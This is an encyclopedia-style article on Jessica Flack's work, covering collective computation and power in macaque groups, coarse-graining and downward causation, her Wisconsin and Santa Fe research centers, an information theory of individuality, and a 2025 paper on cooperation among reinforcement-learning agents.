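A monkey that strongly dislikes being subordinate needs more evidence before it gives in. It fights longer, learns more about its opponent and is less likely to defer to an animal it could beat. When the group's signals come from better-informed monkeys, the resulting distribution of power reflects fighting ability more accurately. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *How living systems compute solutions to problems* (2018), this reluctance is enough for the model to produce an accurate result. The summary also reports that the monkeys' level of aggression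 can change how many of them become disproportionately powerful.

"Conflict of interest" here means only that each monkey in a pair would rather be the dominant one. Sloat pointed out in *Drama Can Result in Better Decisions, New Study on Monkey Business Shows* that such conflicts help everyone only under some conditions. The monkeys have to keep learning while they hold out, and the gain in accuracy has to be worth the additional fighting. In the 2010 analysis, the average monkey received more wrestling, hitting and biting in larger fights. The evidence for the benefit comes from a mathematical model, and the institute wrote in its summary only that real monkeys are "likely" to be stubborn enough.

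A separate model by Conradt and colleagues (2013) gives the general idea some support. In the model, conflicting goals often made shared decisions more accurate, provided that the animals also had some goals in common. Groups whose members all had the same goals often made surprisingly poor decisions.

### Collective computation and coarse-graining

Collective computation is the process by which many individuals, each with partial and noisy information, jointly produce a stable feature of their group. Lee and colleagues list the conditions a group property must meet to count as the output of a computation. Its value must affect the group or its members. It must result from many coordinated interactions among individuals that follow some set of strategies, and it must settle fast enough to matter biologically. Power fits this description well, because it affects which monkeys are able to police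 and stayed stable during the months of observation.

In *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (2017), Flack divides collective computation into two phases. During information accumulation, monkeys learn semi-independently who can beat them. During aggregation, their signals combine these judgments into a measure of agreement.

Both phases involve coarse-graining, which Murray Gell-Mann had explained to Flack over lunch. In her definition, a coarse-grained summary loses detail but stays true to the underlying events and adds no outside information. It must also combine many events into one quantity, unlike lossless compression, which removes repetition without averaging. Temperature is the standard example of coarse-graining, since it summarizes the motion of a huge number of particles.

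Flack argues that living systems make their own summaries, as physicists do, and calls this endogenous coarse-graining. In the macaque group, a subordination signal summarizes a history of fights, and a power score summarizes a network of signals. A monkey that relies on the signal may no longer need to remember every fight, and a few unusual results are less likely to mislead it. Flack says nobody yet knows exactly how this works in memory. She also expects animals' summaries to be less faithful than a physicist's, because animals make mistakes and see only part of what happens.

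### How power acts back on the monkeys

The more controversial part of Flack's theory is that coarse-grained variables influence the individuals that produce them, which philosophers call downward causation. Critics object that a group-level pattern is just the sum of what individuals do, so it cannot be an additional cause. Flack answers that individuals perceive or estimate the pattern and adjust their behavior to it. For example, a monkey that judges itself powerful can risk entering a fight that a weak one would avoid.

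She distinguishes two degrees of this influence. In "apparent" downward causation, at least some individuals respond to an estimate of the group property, even a bad one. "Effective" downward causation requires much more:

- The property predicts the group's future and withstands small disturbances.
- Nearly all individuals use estimates of it to make decisions, and their estimates largely agree.
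- As the estimates converge, individual behavior and the group property become more informative about each other.

When these conditions hold, Flack considers it reasonable to speak of a new level of organization.

Flack's version of downward causation removes the mystery, but it also gives up much of what the philosophers were arguing about. The immediate cause of a monkey's behavior is an estimate in its own brain, which someone who rejects downward causation could accept. Flack leaves open whether her version meets strict definitions of causality.

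The evidence that macaques estimate their own power is also indirect. Powerful monkeys police more, as they would if they knew how the group regarded them. But a monkey could learn from experience that others back down when it approaches, without tracking signals from the whole group. In *An Individual-Oriented Model on the Emergence of Support in Fights*, Hemelrijk and Puga-Gonzalez (2012) simulated animals that avoided risky attacks, became more likely to win after winning, and tended to join nearby fights. Rules like these produced realistic patterns of support in fights without sophisticated reasoning. The model does not test Flack's account of power, but it shows that complex social patterns are weak evidence of complex calculations by individuals.

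### Why call it computation?

Ethologists had long described how fights lead to signals and stable ranks without saying that the group computes anything, so one could object that "computation" merely renames this process. One could say that almost any system that settles into a stable state, such as water settling in a bowl, computes that state.

Flack's reply starts from a difference between living and physical systems. The Collective Computation Group at SFI argues on its website that physical systems produce order by minimizing energy, while living systems also process information. A monkey that misjudges an opponent may get bitten, whereas water has no use for an accurate estimate of its level. Flack told Quanta Magazine that evolution or learning refines the process over time, and that its output may or may not suit the environment. She doesn't mean that anyone wrote a program for the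 group. *Collective Computation in Animal Fission-Fusion Dynamics* traces part of the theory's inspiration to John Hopfield's earlier work on collective computation in neural networks.

The best argument for the term is that it leads researchers to ask questions they would not ask if they were only describing rank. If power is an estimate of fighting ability, they can ask how accurate it is, what makes it more accurate, and how much of it comes from the group's own dynamics. Flack proposes comparing the group's estimate with one made by an ideal observer with complete information. The result about stubborn monkeys came from asking about accuracy in this way. The comparison is much easier in a model than in the real group at Yerkes, where nobody can observe fighting ability directly.

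Flack also argues that the same principles appear in very different systems. Daniels led a study of neurons in macaques that had to decide whether dots on a screen were moving left or right. At first, a few neurons strongly favored one direction, but the researchers needed data from many neurons to predict the monkey's choice. Closer to the decision, the neurons favored the same direction, and single neurons became highly predictive. Brush noted that the equations for power in the monkey group closely resemble those that neuroscientists use for neurons.

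Flack extends the comparison to deep neural networks, the layered programs behind much of modern artificial intelligence. She cites work by Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab that treats each layer as a coarse-graining of the one below, and experiments by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby in which networks first fitted their data and then compressed it. She sees a parallel with accumulation and aggregation, but notes that fitting was the fast phase in those networks, while accumulation is the slow phase in her group's work.

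These similarities could be shallow, since many unrelated processes gather information and then combine it. Flack acknowledges part of this problem when she calls the observation that pooled estimates can beat individual ones "somewhat trivial" and says that general principles would be less interesting if a great many different algorithms produced the same result. Her framework does make at least one falsifiable prediction, which is that group properties that depend mainly on collective computation should scale superlinearly, growing more than proportionally with system size, while those under strong energy constraints should scale sublinearly, as metabolic rate does with body mass. A general mathematical theory was still a goal when she described the field at a workshop covered in *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021).

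## The Wisconsin center, the return to Santa Fe and the later work

In 2011 Flack moved to Madison to set up the Center for Complexity and Collective Computation (C4) at the University of Wisconsin. She and her colleagues did part of the research on the fight records in Madison.

### The center in Madison

C4 was part of the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, an interdisciplinary institute at the university. The center's stated mission, reproduced in Complexity Explorer's *Center for Complexity and Collective Computation*, was to discover the principles of information processing, regulation and computation behind "the emergence of societies of cells and organisms". This mission extended well beyond the study of monkeys, and the center drew on statistical mechanics, information theory and computer science as well as the study of behavior.

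Flack's biographies call her the center's founding director. The Santa Fe Institute later announced that she had built it "from the ground up" and had run it "as co-director". She could have founded the center and shared its direction with Krakauer, whose biographies list him as co-director. It is unclear how they divided the work, but they jointly supervised at least one researcher, Bryan Daniels, who worked on the sparse circuits and the tipping point. He was their postdoc at SFI from 2010 and then in Madison from 2012 to 2015.

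Krakauer earned a doctorate in evolutionary theory at Oxford in 1995, after degrees at the University of London. According to InterPlanetary Festival's *David Krakauer*, he then held a research fellowship in mathematical biology, moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1999, and joined SFI as a professor three years later. He became chair of its faculty in 2009, according to Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Professor David Krakauer*. In Madison, he was the first director of the Wisconsin Institute for Discovery, C4's parent institute. Nautilus' *Ingenious David Krakauer* credits him with bringing together geneticists, game theorists, computational scientists and a cartoonist.

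### Back in Santa Fe

Flack most likely returned to SFI in 2015. SFI's announcement that she had rejoined its resident faculty "this week" as a professor is undated, but other documents narrow down the date. *Life's Information Hierarchy* (Flack, 2014), an essay in SFI's bulletin that April, listed only Wisconsin as her affiliation. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), a preprint from that December, listed both Wisconsin and SFI for her and Krakauer. Krakauer left Madison in the summer of 2015 to become SFI's president while continuing the group's work, and Daniels's post in Madison ended the same year. By July 2017, Quanta Magazine described Flack as an SFI professor.

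The center moved with her to New Mexico, and SFI announced that it would become the Collective Computation Group, keeping the abbreviation C4. Most of her biographies describe Flack as the group's director, while others describe her as running it with Krakauer.

According to the announcement, Flack also said that the question motivating most of her work was whether living systems follow laws that a scientist could derive from the interactions of their parts, or whether accidents of history have made each system irreducibly complicated. The group leans toward laws and argues in the Santa Fe Institute's *Collective Computation Group @ SFI* that finding them would require a theory of how adaptive systems compute despite error and imperfect information.

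In her statement for the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), Flack describes the group's scope as running from societies of cells to "machine-human hybrid societies". An older biography that she wrote includes markets and artificial intelligence among the areas the group had explored or was exploring. But the SFI statement lists neural recordings, animal societies, slime molds and human societies as the sources of data the group had used up to then. Mixed groups of people and machines seem to have been an ambition at that point.

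Flack later extended the account of coarse-graining in a talk on what she calls the Hourglass Theory. She proposed, as the beginnings of a theory, that both simplicity and novelty result when adaptive systems coarse-grain small-scale complexity. The resulting summaries reduce uncertainty, which can allow a wide range of new functions to develop at a larger scale. The macaques are a rough example. Their many fights are the wide bottom of the hourglass, the power structure is its neck, and policing is one of the functions that a stable power structure makes possible.

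### What counts as an individual?

Flack and Krakauer studied biological individuality through both moves. Biologists usually recognize an individual by its skin or membrane, its DNA or its ability to reproduce, but these criteria often fail. Most worker ants in many species never reproduce, a virus cannot copy itself without a host cell, and a human body contains about 37 trillion microbes alongside 30 trillion human cells. The two worked on the problem for most of a decade, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, and recruited Nihat Ay and other colleagues from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences.

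The final version of *The information theory of individuality*, by Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), defines an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality can exist at any level, from molecules to cultures. It comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others.

The mathematics starts with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. The mutual information between two quantities, I(X; Y), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Krakauer and colleagues divide the world into a system, S, and its environment, E, and ask what their present states reveal about the system's next state, S′. They define three measures:

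- **Organismal individuality**, A\* = I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.
- **Colonial individuality**, A = I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
- **Environmental determination**, nC = I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the system.

Four invented cases show how the measures differ. The system and the environment each have two equally likely states, +1 and −1. In the first three cases the environment changes at random.

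| What the system does next | A\* (bits) | A (bits) | nC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps its state if the environment is +1, switches if it is −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps its state, which always matches an unchanging environment | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, neither the system nor the environment alone helps predict the next state, but together they predict it perfectly. Krakauer and colleagues associate this information with colonies, which regulate themselves through constant interaction with their surroundings. In the fourth case, the system already contains all the information the environment could provide. They associate this shared information with organisms, which have absorbed regularities of their surroundings through adaptation or learning. The Santa Fe Institute's summary, *What is an individual?* (2020),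 gives coral reefs and spider webs as examples of colonial forms, and whirlpools as an example of forms that depend on the environment to hold them together.

The paper's own numerical example also uses a two-state system and environment, but with probabilities instead of fixed rules. In a random environment, the organismal and colonial measures are equal as long as the system and environment influence the next state separately, as in the table's first row. As their joint influence grows, the colonial measure rises and the organismal measure falls, unless the system's next state depends strongly on its current one.

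That first row is also awkward for the theory, because a switch that nobody touches would get the highest possible score on both measures, provided an observer did not know in advance which way it was set. Krakauer and colleagues write that something completely insensitive to its environment is neither organismal nor colonial, and not really adaptive, but their formulas for A\* and A do not exclude it.

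Another limit, which the researchers themselves acknowledge, is that neither measure of individuality can fall when an observer widens the boundary, so a monkey plus its surroundings always scores at least as high as the monkey alone. Finding where an individual ends would require a penalty for size, which the paper does not supply. The search would also be enormous, because there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, as *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) points out. For 47 monkeys, with one variable each, that is about 141 trillion. The researchers conceded to Quanta Magazine that they were nowhere near having useful algorithms.

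Maxwell Ramstead, then a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, accepted the group's starting assumptions but objected that the definition needs something more to distinguish organisms from hurricanes. An organism maintains its own boundary, and Ramstead doubted that it could use these measures to maintain it. He was working on an alternative with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose free-energy principle treats self-organizing systems as if they predict their surroundings and try to reduce their errors.

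Whether the theory's breadth is a fault depends on what the theory is used for. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of looking for unfamiliar life on another planet. This calls for a detector that assumes little about biology, and the organism does not need access to the detector's readings. But a detector that also responds to storms and switches would have to be combined with a second test for life. Explaining how organisms stay alive requires the kind of mechanism that Ramstead wants to add.

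Other researchers have since developed the idea. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) applies it to ecosystem models. In these models, a set of species counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and if adding more species makes the prediction worse. The second condition determines where the search stops. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) addresses how to tell two exact copies apart, a problem that does not arise when researchers examine one candidate at a time. Because the copies' contents are identical, the paper measures how much information they share under interventions.

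### A journal and essays

Flack is a chief editor of *Collective Intelligence*, an open-access, cross-disciplinary journal, according to her Santa Fe Institute biography. She also writes long essays for the magazine *Aeon*, including one with Melanie Mitchell, who had directed the summer school Flack attended in Budapest, and one with Cade Massey. According to the biography, she is also interested in how collective effects shape individual and team performance, a more practical subject than most of her research.

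### Cooperation among learning agents

The most direct link between Flack's field and artificial intelligence is a 2025 paper whose fourteen authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, Oxford and Princeton. The first author is Wolfram Barfuss of the University of Bonn. In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025) propose combining complex systems science with multiagent reinforcement learning, in which several computer programs learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards.

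Barfuss and colleagues define collective cooperative intelligence as the ability of a group of intelligent decision-makers to act together for their common welfare by identifying or solving problems their environment poses. Social dilemmas, such as those over fisheries and the climate, make this difficult because everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each gains by being selfish.

Complex systems scientists usually study such dilemmas with models simple enough to solve mathematically. An individual in these models can choose "cooperate" directly, and strategies often spread because individuals copy whoever is doing well. The models show clearly why cooperation appears or collapses, but they leave out most of what people can do, such as planning ahead or guessing what others think. Reinforcement learning can represent more of this. Its agents may have to learn which sequence of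 actions amounts to cooperating, in a large and changing environment. But the simulations take a lot of computation and involve so much randomness that their results are hard to interpret.

To combine the two, Barfuss and colleagues replace the noisy learning program with an equation for its average behavior:

new probability of an action = old probability × e^(ηδ) / Z

δ is how much better or worse than expected the action turns out on average, η is the learning rate, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. In an invented example, an agent cooperates half the time, and ηδ is 0.2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Its chance of cooperating then rises to about 55 percent.

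They illustrate the method with two agents that share an environment with two states, prosperous and degraded. Each agent gains in the short run by defecting, or exploiting the other, but each defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses at the next step. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 points at every step until the environment recovers. Recovery has a 1 percent chance at each step, so it takes about 100 steps on average.

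The outcome depends on the discount factor, which sets how much the agents care about the future. At 0.7, a reward five steps away is worth about 17 percent of the same reward now, and at 0.85 about 44 percent. Barfuss and colleagues ran the equations from 250 random starting points for each value:

- **Below 0.7**, the agents always ended up defecting.
- **Above 0.85**, they always ended up cooperating.
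- **In between**, either outcome was possible, depending on where they started.

Near the boundary between the two outcomes, learning could look finished when it was not. Two pairs of agents with almost identical starting strategies seemed to settle after about 180 steps and stayed there for over 200 more, but then one pair moved to cooperation and the other to defection.

When the discount factor rose slowly during learning, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83, and when it fell again they kept cooperating until about 0.7. Barfuss and colleagues interpret this hysteresis as a form of collective memory, because the agents' behavior depends on past conditions as well as present ones.

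The example shows that concern for the future can sustain cooperation without any reward for returning favors. But it reveals little about cooperation in large groups, the problem that the paper opens with. Barfuss and colleagues think it "highly likely" that similar tipping points occur in large simulations, but they leave open under what conditions. They also suggest that large language models could help researchers study mixed groups of people and machines.

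The proposal fits Flack's earlier work. Her group had already looked for a tipping point in the macaque fights, and according to her SFI biography, biology is more about "complexity begets complexity" than about complexity arising from simple parts. The methods differ, though, because the 2025 example assumes its agents' rewards and inductive game theory does not.

### Present position

Flack's current affiliation is uncertain. An online reference entry described her in November 2026 as a former SFI professor but gave no date or reason for her leaving, and no reliable source confirms that she has left. The June 2025 paper is the latest available dated source that lists SFI as her affiliation, though the address may reflect where she worked when it was submitted. Biographies at SFI and at Edge, an online science magazine, still call her a professor and the group's director, but they are undated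 and could be out of date.
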